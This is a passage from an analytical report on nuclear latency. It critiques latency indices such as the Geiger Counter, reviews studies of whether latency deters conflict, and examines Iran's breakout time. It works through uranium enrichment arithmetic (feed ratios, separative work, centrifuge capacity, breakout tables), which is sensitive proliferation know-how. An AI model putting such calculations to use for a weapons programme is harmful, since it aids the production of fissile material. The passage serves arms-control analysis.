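| Hostile rhetoric | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Lack of transparency | 21 | 24 | +3 |
| Nuclear breakout | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sensitive nuclear capabilities | 22 | 27 | +5 |
| Beyond breakout (weaponization) | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| **Total** | **151** | **157** | **+6** |

The Geiger Counter is meant to measure threat, which includes hostility as well as capability, so it is broader than a measure of latency. The three nuclear parts at the bottom of the table rose by 11 points, from 73 to 84 out of 90. The total rose by only 6, mainly because the analysts cut the score for hostile actions after Israel badly weakened Iran's allies and air defences. The change in the total therefore understates the increase in nuclear capability by nearly half.

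It is also debatable whether that cut should have lowered the total. Albright and colleagues write that the conflict, which Iran was losing, had made its government more likely to decide to build nuclear weapons. The same setbacks therefore reduced one part of the threat and may have increased another. Adding the parts together assumes that each contributes separately to the danger, but a government may want a bomb because its army has been weakened.

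Another problem is that the breakout score can't go any higher. The institute has given it the full 30 points since 2022, when it judged that Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make an explosive directly. Iran's stock of that material grew from 128 kg to 275 kg between November 2023 and February 2025, but the breakout score stayed the same. The larger stock and Iran's growing ability to make weapons-grade uranium at its underground Fordow plant helped raise the score for sensitive capabilities. But the institute also discusses that ability under breakout, so the two parts overlap.

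Each part has the same maximum, so hostile speeches can add as many points as the ability to produce bomb material. The points within each part depend on judgement. The analysts say they stopped at 27 for sensitive capabilities to leave room for further steps, such as enriching small amounts of uranium to 90 percent. Another group with the same evidence could reasonably have chosen 24 or 29. Such small differences can change the label. The top category, "Extreme Danger", begins at 151, and in February 2024 one point less would have put Iran in "High Danger".

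Expert judgement has some advantages. The analysts could consider reports that Iranian scientists were exploring a faster and cruder way to build a bomb, a possibility that no ν-CLEAR indicator covers. They also explain each change in several paragraphs, and a reader who disagrees with one part can adjust it, which makes the separate scores more useful than the total. *Iran nuclear monitor* (Geranmayeh, 2026), a regularly updated report from the European Council on Foreign Relations, uses its indicators to assess which of six scenarios for Iran's nuclear programme best fits the current evidence.

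### What the number measures

A statistical model will produce a score from almost any set of indicators, and what the score means depends largely on which indicators are chosen. Kaplow (2015) also applies item response theory to states and nuclear weapons, but its indicators are the non-proliferation agreements each state has joined, so the score measures states' policy preferences rather than their ability to build nuclear weapons.

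ν-CLEAR combines several kinds of evidence. Exploring nuclear weapons is partly a political choice, so a country with the same plants and engineers as its neighbour could get a different score because its leaders showed more interest in a bomb. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to measure latency separately from motive. There is also a risk of circular reasoning. If a score already takes account of whether a country has nuclear weapons, it will naturally be higher for countries that have them, and researchers can't treat that as evidence that the score predicts who will build them.

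Neither kind of score is measured in units of time, so a one-point rise in θ, or the six-point rise in Iran's Geiger Counter total, can't be translated directly into weeks or months closer to a weapon. Researchers could try to convert scores into times by checking how long past programmes took to build a weapon from each score, but only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and they differed greatly in urgency and outside help.

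A tool from Texas A&M University estimates time directly. Charlton, in *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool*, defines latency as the expected time a state would take to develop a nuclear weapon that it could deliver by conventional means. The estimate depends on the state's progress towards a weapon and on its motivations and intentions. A government can compare the estimate with the time it would need to respond. However, an election could reduce the estimate from five years to three, for example, without changing what the country can build.

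## Do findings about latent nuclear states depend on which measure is used?

Some findings depend on the measure, but the main disagreement, over whether latency deters attacks, probably has other causes. Researchers have reached different conclusions using the same dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants and nearly the same definition of a latent state. The measure matters more for findings that depend on the kind or amount of latency, because a yes-or-no measure puts a small, open laboratory and a large, secret plant in the same category.

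Latency could deter attacks on a state or provoke them. In 2004 ElBaradei said that a really smart country doesn't need to develop a weapon, only the capability, and called this "the best deterrence". Fuhrmann quoted the remark in a 2025 article for War on the Rocks, a national security website. A possible attacker might hold back for fear that its target would respond by building a bomb. But a rival might also attack to prevent the target from building one, as Israel did by bombing nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

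### Fewer disputes for latent targets

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested both possibilities by adding latency to an existing model of how nuclear weapons affect conflict. Their data run from 1945 to 2000, and each row is a directed pair of countries in one year. For example, Iraq as a possible attacker of Iran in 1980 is one row, and Iran as a possible attacker of Iraq is another. The outcome is whether the first country started a militarised dispute, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used military force against the second. They fitted a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

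P(A starts a dispute with B) = Φ(β₀ + β₁ × latency of A + β₂ × latency of B + other factors)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, converts the sum in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1. Under their simple rule, latency is 1 for any unarmed country with a working ENR plant and 0 otherwise. The other factors include distance, rivalry, alliances and nuclear weapons. If latency deters attacks, β₂ should be negative.

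Fuhrmann and Tkach found that, with other factors held at their averages, latent countries were nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute than countries without latency, and 77 percent more likely to start one. They then added a variable for whether each country was actively trying to build nuclear weapons. Latent countries were still less likely to face disputes, but the link between latency and starting them was no longer statistically significant. Countries with active weapons programmes did start more disputes, so those programmes may account for much of that link.

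Latency and weapons programmes are hard to separate because most latent countries have also had a weapons programme. Of the 32 countries that Whitlark and Mehta count as latent at some time, ten have or once had nuclear weapons. Another 17 had a weapons programme at some point, and only Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain never did.

Whitlark and Mehta also find that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity lead countries to acquire latency, while energy needs generally do not. This complicates any comparison between latent and non-latent states. A country with dangerous neighbours is more likely both to build an ENR plant and to get into disputes, which could make latency look more harmful than it is. Latency could also look more protective than it is if a country is safe because of a powerful ally. Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for some of these differences,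 but they call their evidence preliminary and say it doesn't establish that latency caused the reduction in disputes.

### The same plants, different answers

Mehta and Whitlark (2017) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*: latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and a country's chance of being the target of a violent dispute. Latent countries were no better at forcing others to give way, started more disputes, and were more likely to face US sanctions.

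Mehta and Whitlark also defined latency by ENR plants, so the problem with steel and acid production doesn't arise here. One difference is that Fuhrmann and Tkach counted all militarised disputes, including threats and shows of force that never led to violence, whereas Mehta and Whitlark looked at violent ones. The results could both be right if latency discourages a government from making threats but doesn't stop one that is already prepared to fight.

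Later research makes it even less likely that coding explains the disagreement. *When personalism matters* (2024) discusses an earlier test of whether hawkish leaders, who favour military solutions, make latent states more aggressive. That test used the latency variable from Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset and applied the same rule, yet it found no significant effect of latency on a country's chance of being targeted, whether its leader was a hawk or a dove.

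In the study, latent states did start more disputes under both hawks and doves. Among countries without latency, hawks started more disputes than doves, but among latent countries the difference was not significant. The results therefore did not support the study's hypothesis that latency emboldens hawks more than doves.

*When personalism matters* itself uses the same plants to measure latency, and supports Fuhrmann and Tkach on deterrence. It covers directed pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000 and finds that latent states faced fewer disputes. The result also held with fixed effects, which compare each pair with itself in different years. This rules out explanations based on anything constant about the pair, such as geography, but not those based on something else that changed when a country opened its first plant.

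The article uses eight yes-or-no questions to score regimes from 0 to 1 on personalism, the extent to which one leader rules with few constraints. Its main finding is that latency had a statistically significant association with starting disputes only in regimes that scored above about 0.66. Most regimes score close to 0 or 1, so there are few cases in the middle to show where the association becomes significant.

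For a typical pair of countries, the article estimates that latency raises the chance of one starting a dispute with the other from 0.015 percent a year to 0.021 percent. That is a 40 percent increase, but only six more disputes a year for every 100,000 such pairs. The risk is low because most pairs are far apart and have little to fight about. The absolute increase could be much larger for hostile neighbours, whose risk is higher to begin with.

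| Study | How it measured latency | What it compared | Disputes against latent states | Disputes started by latent states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Any ENR plant in operation | Directed pairs of countries, 1945–2000 | Fewer | More, until they controlled for weapons programmes |
| Mehta and Whitlark | ENR plants | Violent disputes | No significant difference | More |
| Test of hawkish leaders | Any ENR plant in operation | Single countries by year, up to 2004 | No significant difference | More |
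| *When personalism matters* | Any ENR plant in operation | Directed pairs of countries, 1945–2000 | Fewer | More, mainly under personalist rule |

Both studies of directed pairs of countries found a deterrent effect, but the test that used single countries did not. An analysis of pairs can account for the distance and rivalry between the two countries. An analysis of single countries records only whether anyone started a dispute with a country that year, so five disputes count the same as one.

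Findings may also depend on the control variables, since two studies can use the same latency variable and still estimate different things. The test of hawkish leaders controlled for whether a country had secret ENR plants and whether it had plants under international inspection. Generally, only a country with ENR plants can have either, so these controls absorb part of what the latency variable would otherwise measure. The remaining estimate mostly describes countries whose plants are neither secret nor inspected.

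The findings may also conflict less than they appear to. A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, because its margin of error may include a substantial reduction in disputes. The two positive results also aren't independent, because they use the same plant data and mostly the same years.

These results don't rule out that the definition of latency affects the findings. Three of the studies in the table count even the smallest laboratories. A more direct test would be to run one model several times, first counting any plant as latency, then excluding laboratories, and then counting only countries that could make enough material for a bomb. If the deterrent effect came from fear of a bomb, it should be stronger in the last group. If it were just as strong for countries with only a laboratory, something else about those countries would probably be the cause.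 Fuhrmann and Tkach left the effect of different degrees of latency to later research.

### When the kind of latency matters

Research on cooperation provides clearer evidence that the measure matters. *Atomic Ambiguity*, by Whitlark, Mehta and Eleonora Mattiacci, uses records of diplomatic events to study how the United States treats latent countries. It finds that the United States made more cooperative overtures to countries with openly declared laboratory-scale ENR plants, and fewer to countries that made a concerted effort to keep their plants secret, whether those plants were laboratory-scale or the larger pilot-scale.

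A single variable for latency would combine these opposite effects, so the result would depend on how many secret and open plants were in the sample, and could show no relationship at all. Whitlark and Mehta report that Japan, an example of a country with open plants, received considerable American military and economic assistance after 1972 while it kept its civilian programme visible.

The amount of latency may matter too. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that states using the possibility of building a bomb as a bargaining chip with Washington do best with an intermediate amount of latency, around the point at which they become able to produce fissile material. A state with very little latency can't make a convincing threat to build a bomb. A state very close to a bomb can make the threat easily, but has trouble convincing others that it will stop if they meet its demands. Volpe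 (2023) notes that some states have won concessions from superpowers this way, while many others have tried and failed.

A yes-or-no measure could easily miss this pattern. Suppose demands succeed 10 percent of the time for states with little latency, 40 percent for states with a moderate amount and 10 percent for states with a lot. If a researcher codes the moderate and high groups as latent, and four-fifths of those states are in the high group, latent states will succeed 16 percent of the time overall. That is close to the 10 percent for other states, and a small sample might not reveal the difference. This could explain why Mehta and Whitlark found that latency did not help states get their way.

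Volpe's theory explains the disagreement over deterrence less well. It mainly concerns compellence, which means making another government change what it is doing, whereas deterrence means persuading it not to act. A state might be unable to use its latent capability to extract money or a security guarantee and still be able to discourage an invasion. The theory is also difficult to test without a clear upper limit for the middle range. A list of plants doesn't provide one, and an estimate of breakout time in weeks or months might be more useful.

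### Conditions for deterrence without weapons

Fuhrmann's later work also moves away from the idea that latency has one effect everywhere. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, he describes three ways in which a country could deter an attacker without having a bomb:

- **Proliferation:** the country could respond to an attack by building nuclear weapons, which would leave the attacker with a more dangerous rival.
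- **Delayed attack:** it could build a weapon during a long war and use it against the attacker.
- **Doubt:** the attacker might not be sure that the country has no weapon already.

All three are less reliable than having an arsenal, and Fuhrmann proposes three conditions that make success more likely. The country must be able to make fissile material. It must have a lot at stake, or others will doubt that it would accept the consequences of building a bomb. And it must be able to reassure others that it isn't intent on building one anyway. Fuhrmann bases the last condition on a general principle of deterrence, that a threat to punish someone for acting includes a promise not to punish them if they refrain. So if a country is going to build the bomb whatever happens, its rivals gain nothing by leaving it alone.

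An ENR variable measures only the first of these conditions. The 40 percent figure is therefore an average across countries that met all three and countries that didn't, and a sample with a different mix could produce a different result. Testing the theory properly would require data on stakes and reassurance for every country in every year, and both are harder to observe than an ENR plant.

Fuhrmann restated the conditions in August 2026, when War on the Rocks asked him to revisit his 2025 argument. He acknowledged that the path for countries seeking leverage this way "can be rocky and uncertain", but he still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed, partly because few if any foreign observers think they are running weapons programmes. All three are also US allies, so their remaining at peace would be weak evidence for the theory, because American protection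 could explain it equally well.

### Iran as a test

Iran, which had no such ally, was a harder test. In June 2026 the *Texas National Security Review* published *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* by Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst. Brewer writes that Iran arguably met all three conditions between 2023 and 2025, so its latency should have protected it. But Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025.

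Iran did have some early success. In November 2023 and March 2024, Washington persuaded its European partners not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. The threats became explicit in April 2024, after Iran had fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel and was waiting for Israel to respond. The officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran would reconsider its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked the sites.

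Israel's response that month was limited: it destroyed air-defence equipment that protected a nuclear site but did not attack the site itself. In October 2024 it attacked much more widely, hitting missile factories, air defences and a building where Iran had once tested explosives for its weapons programme, but it again avoided the enrichment plants. Brewer attributes this mainly to pressure from the Biden administration, and points out that Israel attacked those plants once a different US president was willing to approve it.

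Iranian officials made fewer threats in the autumn of 2024, even though the danger of an attack was greater. Brewer infers that they had come to think such threats were more likely to provoke Israel than restrain it. Meanwhile, Iranian scientists were quietly doing work that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon.

That work makes it doubtful that Iran met the reassurance condition, though the answer depends on how the condition is defined. Brewer's version requires that a programme not be unambiguously intended to produce weapons. Iran passes that test, with a caveat, because US and Israeli intelligence agreed that its leader had not decided to build a bomb. In August 2026 Fuhrmann described the condition as being able to reassure others, and Iran looks much more likely to fail that version. Brewer himself writes that Iran's assurances had become increasingly thin. A critic can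 therefore count Iran as a case that met the conditions and was attacked, while a defender can say that it never met them.

An older version of the theory would be easier to defend. According to *When personalism matters*, one of the conditions Fuhrmann set out in 2017 was that the attacker must believe an attack would not make a bomb less likely. Brewer thinks Israel's good intelligence on Iran's programme made it confident that it could detect a rush to build a weapon and strike before Iran finished. If so, Iran's case did not meet that condition. This also suggests a limit to latent deterrence in general, because the threat to build a bomb is weak when the other side expects to stop it.

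Fuhrmann and Tkach estimated that latent countries face fewer disputes on average, which can be true even if some of them suffer serious attacks. Their conflict data also end in 2000, before Iran moved its enrichment work to Natanz.

How strongly Iran counts against Fuhrmann's conditions depends on how often they are supposed to lead to success. Suppose his theory implies success in 80 percent of cases that meet the conditions, and a rival theory implies success in 30 percent. If the two theories start out equally likely, one failure lowers the probability of Fuhrmann's to about 22 percent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7)). If his theory instead implies success in half of such cases, the probability falls only to about 42 percent. Fuhrmann says the conditions maximise the likelihood of success, but he doesn't say how high that likelihood is.

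A detailed case study can provide evidence that a regression can't. Officials' own accounts suggest that fear of a larger Iranian nuclear programme influenced American decisions in 2023 and early 2024, which supports part of the theory. The accounts also indicate why this fear had less effect on Israel, which was more willing to take risks after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

The effect of latency on the attacks is harder to work out from this one case. Brewer concludes that Iran's security declined as its nuclear capability grew. But over the same period Israel crippled Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah and destroyed Iran's best air defences, which made an attack less risky. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, on a larger scale, after the earlier strikes had eliminated Iran's near-term breakout option. If a short breakout time had been the main reason for attacking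 Iran, lengthening it should have made another attack less likely.

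## How is breakout time calculated for an enrichment programme?

Analysts work out how much separative work a state still has to do to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They divide that by the work its centrifuges can do in a year and add any time needed to prepare the plant:

breakout time = (separative work needed ÷ capacity per year) + set-up time

Anyone can do this on a spreadsheet in a few minutes. The inputs are harder, because outsiders can only estimate some of them.

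### Balancing the uranium

An enrichment plant splits the uranium it takes in, called the feed, into two streams. The product contains a higher share of uranium-235, and the tails are the depleted uranium left over. No uranium disappears along the way, so both the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must balance:

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and tails (W stands for waste), and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. Together the two equations give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

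F / P = (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

If natural uranium at 0.711 percent uranium-235 is enriched to 90 percent, with tails at 0.4 percent, each kilogram of product requires (0.9 − 0.004) / (0.00711 − 0.004), or 288 kg, of feed. The other 287 kg become tails, which contain more than half of the original uranium-235. Running the tails down to 0.3 percent would recover more of it and cut the feed to 218 kg, but would take more enrichment work.

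### Measuring the work

To measure that work, analysts use a "value function", which Wood and colleagues credit to the physicist Paul Dirac:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets purer in either one, so depleted tails have a high value too. "Value" here does not mean price or usefulness. V is defined so that, in theory, a centrifuge adds the same total value each year whatever the concentration of the gas inside it, so a single rating in SWU per year can describe a machine at every level of enrichment.

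Separative work is the total value of the two streams that leave the plant, minus the value of the feed:

separative work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

In the example, V is 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives 1.76 + 1,571.40 − 1,402.74 = 170.42 SWU for one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. Rounding early can cause a large error because the result is a small difference between two large numbers.

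### From nine months to one

The same formula shows how much enrichment work is saved by starting with uranium that is already enriched. Simon Henderson published three examples in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, using a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first test of a hydrogen weapon. All three have a 90 percent product and 0.4 percent tails, and differ only in the feed. The last two columns of the table below apply these examples to one significant quantity, about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent, and to a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year.

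| Feed | Feed per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | SWU for one significant quantity | Time at 6,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 288 kg | 170.42 | 4,734 | 9.5 months |
| 3.67% | 27.4 kg | 63.29 | 1,758 | 3.5 months |
| 19.75% | 4.6 kg | 17.70 | 492 | 1 month |

The plant is the same in every row. A state that already has enough 3.67 percent uranium finishes almost three times as fast as one starting from natural uranium, and Wood and his co-authors also give a factor of roughly three. A state with enough 19.75 percent uranium finishes more than nine times as fast.

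### Why the first few percent take most of the work

Subtracting one row from another gives the work in each stage of making a single kilogram at 90 percent:

| Stage | Uranium going in | Uranium coming out | SWU | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% to 3.67% | 288 kg | 27.4 kg | 107.1 | 63% |
| 3.67% to 19.75% | 27.4 kg | 4.6 kg | 45.6 | 27% |
| 19.75% to 90% | 4.6 kg | 1 kg | 17.7 | 10% |

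The last stage takes about ten times as much work per kilogram of feed as the first, but by then the plant has only about 1/62 as much uranium to process.

A state can do the first stage openly, under inspection, as part of making reactor fuel. Wood and his co-authors therefore consider a breakout from natural uranium less credible than one from a stock of reactor-grade material. They suggest storing enriched uranium away from the plant and in a chemical form that centrifuges can't use, so that the state would need time to recover it. They add that this works only for small plants, because a state with a large one could break out quickly even from natural uranium.

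Blending enriched uranium back down to the natural level undoes more of the work, because the state then has to repeat the first stage in full.

### Rebuilding the one-year figure

The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* attributes the one-year breakout time under the 2015 agreement to two limits. Iran could keep only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, at no more than 3.67 percent, and could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model. Each centrifuge has a capacity of roughly 1 SWU a year, so together they provide about 5,060 SWU a year.

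The 300 kg is the weight of uranium hexafluoride, including the fluorine. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, give the uranium content as 202.8 kg. At 27.4 kg of feed per kilogram of product, that yields 7.4 kg of weapons-grade uranium for about 468 SWU. The other 20.4 kg has to be made from natural uranium, which takes about 3,473 SWU at 170.42 SWU per kilogram of product. The total is 3,941 SWU, which would take the permitted machines a little over nine months. Treating the 300 kg as pure uranium would make the estimate almost a month too short.

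*Coming Up Short*, a blog post on Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* page, also arrives at nine months, by a different route.

In the post's model, Iran reinstalls two groups of about 170 stored centrifuges each month. It accumulates enough 3.67 percent uranium by the end of the seventh month, then spends just under two more months enriching it to 90 percent. The extra machines shorten the job, but the model assumes much richer tails in the second stage, so each kilogram of product requires about 40 kg of feed instead of 27. The model also counts the 300 kg as uranium. The post then adds time to reconfigure the plant, which raises the estimate from nine months to "closer to a year", and describes this step as involving some hand-waving.

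Lower output per centrifuge can close the gap. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* used production data from Natanz to put the average IR-1 at 0.79 SWU a year. At that rate, the 5,060 machines produce about 4,000 SWU a year and need 11.8 months to produce the same 3,941 SWU. Albright and Burkhard usually allow between two weeks and two-thirds of a month for set-up, which brings the total to just over a year.

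However, that calculation excludes stored centrifuges. If Iran reinstalled IR-1s at the blog post's rate, the ideal calculation would give about nine months, even at 0.79 SWU per machine. Albright and Burkhard include reinstalled IR-1s, but their calculator still gives 12.4 months. They also assume that slightly less material is needed, 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in total, which would bring the ideal figure closer to eight months. On these assumptions, set-up time and the lower efficiency of a real plant account for roughly four months of their estimate.

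The Wisconsin Project also estimates one year, but from different assumptions. It ignores the 300 kg stock, which lengthens the estimate, and assumes less uranium per weapon, which shortens it. These choices nearly cancel out, leaving about 4,000 SWU. Because analysts can reach "one year" from quite different assumptions, their agreement on it is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The agreement's two limits also reinforced each other. Before it, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and far more low-enriched uranium than one bomb requires. Counting every machine at 1 SWU a year, the ideal arithmetic gives these times:

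| | Ample 3.67% uranium | Only 300 kg of 3.67% gas |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 centrifuges | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges | 4.2 months | 9.3 months |

Neither limit alone would have come close to a year.

### How much can one centrifuge do?

Inspectors can count centrifuges, but they have to infer each machine's output from how much enriched uranium the plant produces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* gave an early estimate of about 0.5 separative work units (SWU) a year per machine. Estimates still varied widely in 2015, when Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and Henderson reported in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* that the United States used 0.9 to 1.0 and Iran used 0.66. They thought the true figure might be 1.3,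 because the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said that the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. They presumed that he was giving a figure for uranium hexafluoride, and the equivalent figure for uranium is about a third lower.

Applied to the 3,941 SWU from the agreement's limits, without set-up time or reinstalled machines, the ratings give very different answers:

| SWU per IR-1 per year | Breakout time |
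|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.7 months |
| 0.66 | 14.2 months |
| 0.79 | 11.8 months |
| 1.0 | 9.3 months |
| 1.3 | 7.2 months |

Heinonen and Henderson had a reason to suspect that the machines could produce more than their record showed. If some were broken or disconnected, dividing the plant's output by the number installed would understate what a working machine could do. The Wisconsin Project adds that Iran could have deliberately lowered output. It could also have run more machines when inspectors were away, which would make each one look more productive than it was.

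Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends a figure of about 1 SWU. It argues that Iran had little reason to hold its machines back for years, because it wanted a large stock of enriched uranium to strengthen its position. That is a sensible argument about motive, but it doesn't settle whether Iran could have improved the machines later. The United States also had better evidence than the public record. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), *The New York Times* reported in 2015 that the United States ran its own IR-1s to check its assumptions. Newer Iranian models have a much shorter public record, so their ratings are less certain.

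### Which inputs matter most?

The enrichment level of the stock can affect breakout time more than any other input, followed by capacity. The table starts from the agreement's limits, with 1 SWU per machine, 0.4 percent tails and no set-up time, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3 months |
| **Stock** | |
| No enriched uranium | 11.2 months |
| 600 kg of 3.67% gas | 7.5 months |
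| 300 kg of gas, but at 19.75% | 1.2 months |
| **Capacity** | |
| Half | 18.7 months |
| Double | 4.7 months |
| **Tails** | |
| 0.3% | 10.5 months |
| 0.5% | 8.5 months |
| **Amount of 90% uranium** | |
| 20 kg | 6.2 months |
| 55.6 kg (two significant quantities) | 20.6 months |

Doubling the stock at 3.67 percent shortens breakout time by less than two months, because 600 kg is still too little for a bomb and the plant has to make up the rest from natural uranium. Keeping the stock at 300 kg but raising its enrichment to 19.75 percent shortens it by eight months, because the stock then contains more than enough uranium-235 for a significant quantity and the plant only has to complete the last stage of enrichment.

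Albright and Burkhard estimate that starting with uranium enriched to 4.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent can cut breakout time by 15 to 20 percent. The higher starting enrichment also reduces the gas needed for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from about 1,250 kg to 900 kg, so a stock that is too small at 3.5 percent may be enough at 4.5 percent.

Doubling capacity halves the enrichment time, but capacity can change during a breakout. Albright and Burkhard's estimate of 12.4 months falls to seven or eight if Iran also reinstalls the 1,000 more advanced IR-2m centrifuges it had put into storage, each rated at about 3.6 SWU. How fast a state can install centrifuges may therefore matter as much as how many are running at the start. Brookings notes that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year, so at that pace it would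 have needed more than two years to reinstall all the machines the agreement put into storage.

The choice of tails makes a modest difference when natural uranium is the main feed. Leaving 0.5 percent uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.4 saves less than a month and requires about 50 percent more natural uranium. The choice matters more when a state has a large stock of enriched uranium, because it can use more feed to save time. Going from 3.67 to 90 percent takes about 63 SWU and 27 kg of feed per kilogram of product with tails of 0.4 percent, but about 40 SWU and 41 kg with tails of 1.5 percent.

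The amount of uranium assumed per weapon is partly a matter of convention. The Wisconsin Project assumes 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, of which a fifth is lost in processing. Critics of the 2015 agreement also argued that a bomb might need less than a significant quantity. Brookings replied that a state risking so much on its first bomb would want to be certain it worked, and so would be unlikely to skimp on material. Using 20 kg cuts the estimate in the table by a third, which is more than the 28 percent reduction in material, because the stock of enriched uranium covers a larger share of the smaller total.

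Modest differences in assumptions can add up to a large difference in breakout time. For a plant fed with ample low-enriched uranium, the Wisconsin Project calculates 955 SWU per weapon, assuming 20 kg per weapon and tails of 1 percent. Garwin's spreadsheet gives 1,758 SWU for a full significant quantity with tails of 0.4 percent. A plant with 5,060 machines, each producing 0.79 SWU a year, would take 2.9 months by the first calculation and 5.3 months by the second.

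Set-up time matters more when enrichment is faster. Two weeks of set-up adds only 5 percent to an estimate of 9.3 months. With enough 19.75 percent feed, the permitted machines would need 35 days, and two weeks of set-up would add about 40 percent. With enough 60 percent feed, the machines would need about nine days for one significant quantity, which is less than the set-up time. An estimate of a week or so therefore depends heavily on whether the plant is ready to start.

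### What the simple arithmetic ignores

The separative-work formula gives the minimum work needed for a given set of inputs. Real plants need more because they waste some of it, for example by mixing streams already enriched to different levels. A plant built to make reactor fuel is also poorly suited to making weapons-grade uranium.

Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated a typical first-generation machine, using natural or already enriched uranium as feed. According to a summary by Wood and his co-authors, a plant with about 5,900 machines fed with natural uranium could produce about 40 kg of highly enriched uranium in a year without being reconfigured. If the operators first reconfigured part of the plant, which could take several weeks or months, it could produce more than 90 kg a year. At those rates, producing one significant quantity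 would take a little over eight months without reconfiguration, or less than four months plus the time needed to reconfigure. Both cases use the same number and type of machines, so an estimate based only on their total SWU rating would be the same for both.

Albright and Burkhard correct for such losses by adjusting the ideal figures to match detailed computer simulations of Iran's plants. Their institute ran these simulations with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia. They warn that the unadjusted arithmetic seriously underestimates breakout times for small and less advanced programmes like Iran's. The size of the correction depends on the plant, so an analyst can't add the same percentage for every plant.

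Not all of a state's enriched uranium is ready to use. In February 2020 Iran had 1,020.9 kg of uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, but Albright and Burkhard left out the 268.5 kg that was below 2 percent. They judged that using it would require changes to the plant and would save little time, if any. Uranium stored as an oxide must be converted back to gas before it can be enriched further. The enrichment level may also be uncertain, because the IAEA reports uranium as enriched "up to" a given percentage. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) therefore treat Iran's "up to 60 percent" uranium as 54 percent on average. With their other assumptions, that raises the work for one weapon from about 79 SWU to 96.

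Machines also break, especially when operators install them in a hurry, and newly started ones run for a while before they yield any product. Sabotage has interrupted Iran's programme several times. Analysts differ over how much of this to include. Lincy and Milhollin calculate a theoretical minimum and say that the actual time would probably be longer. Albright and Burkhard aim for a "realistic minimum", which allows for breakage and inefficiency but not for every problem Iran has had. Because both figures are minimums, a government that reads either as an average will expect the material sooner than it would probably arrive.

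## Why have breakout estimates for Iran changed and disagreed?

Iran's breakout time fell from at least a year to about a week mainly because Iran built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Many estimates seem to conflict because some measure only the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon, while others measure the time needed to build a working device. Breakout time has also been harder to estimate since June 2025 because inspectors can't check how much of its enriched uranium Iran can still reach or how many centrifuges it has.

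| Date | Who made the estimate | Material for one weapon | A working device |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015, before the agreement | US government | 2 to 3 months | – |
| 2015, under the agreement | US government | At least 1 year | About 1 year |
| March and April 2022 | US State Department | As little as 1 week | About 1 year |
| March 2023 | General Mark Milley | – | Several months |
| September 2023 | Institute for Science and International Security | 12 days | – |
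| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than 1 week | – |
| Before the June 2025 attacks | US intelligence | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 to 6 months |
| Before the June 2025 attacks | Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency | – | 15 days, for a crude device |
| After the June 2025 attacks | US intelligence | – | 9 months to 1 year |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | – | Unchanged |

### A year as the target

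When negotiators announced the outline of the nuclear agreement in April 2015, the US government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, but only about half were enriching uranium. An idealized calculation gives that half a breakout time of about two months if they started with plenty of low-enriched uranium, which is close to the US estimate.

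In the nuclear talks with Iran, breakout time was an unclassified proxy for the country's capability to build weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. A State Department official told the service in 2021 that breakout time was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals. The United States wanted it to be at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice a breakout and respond.

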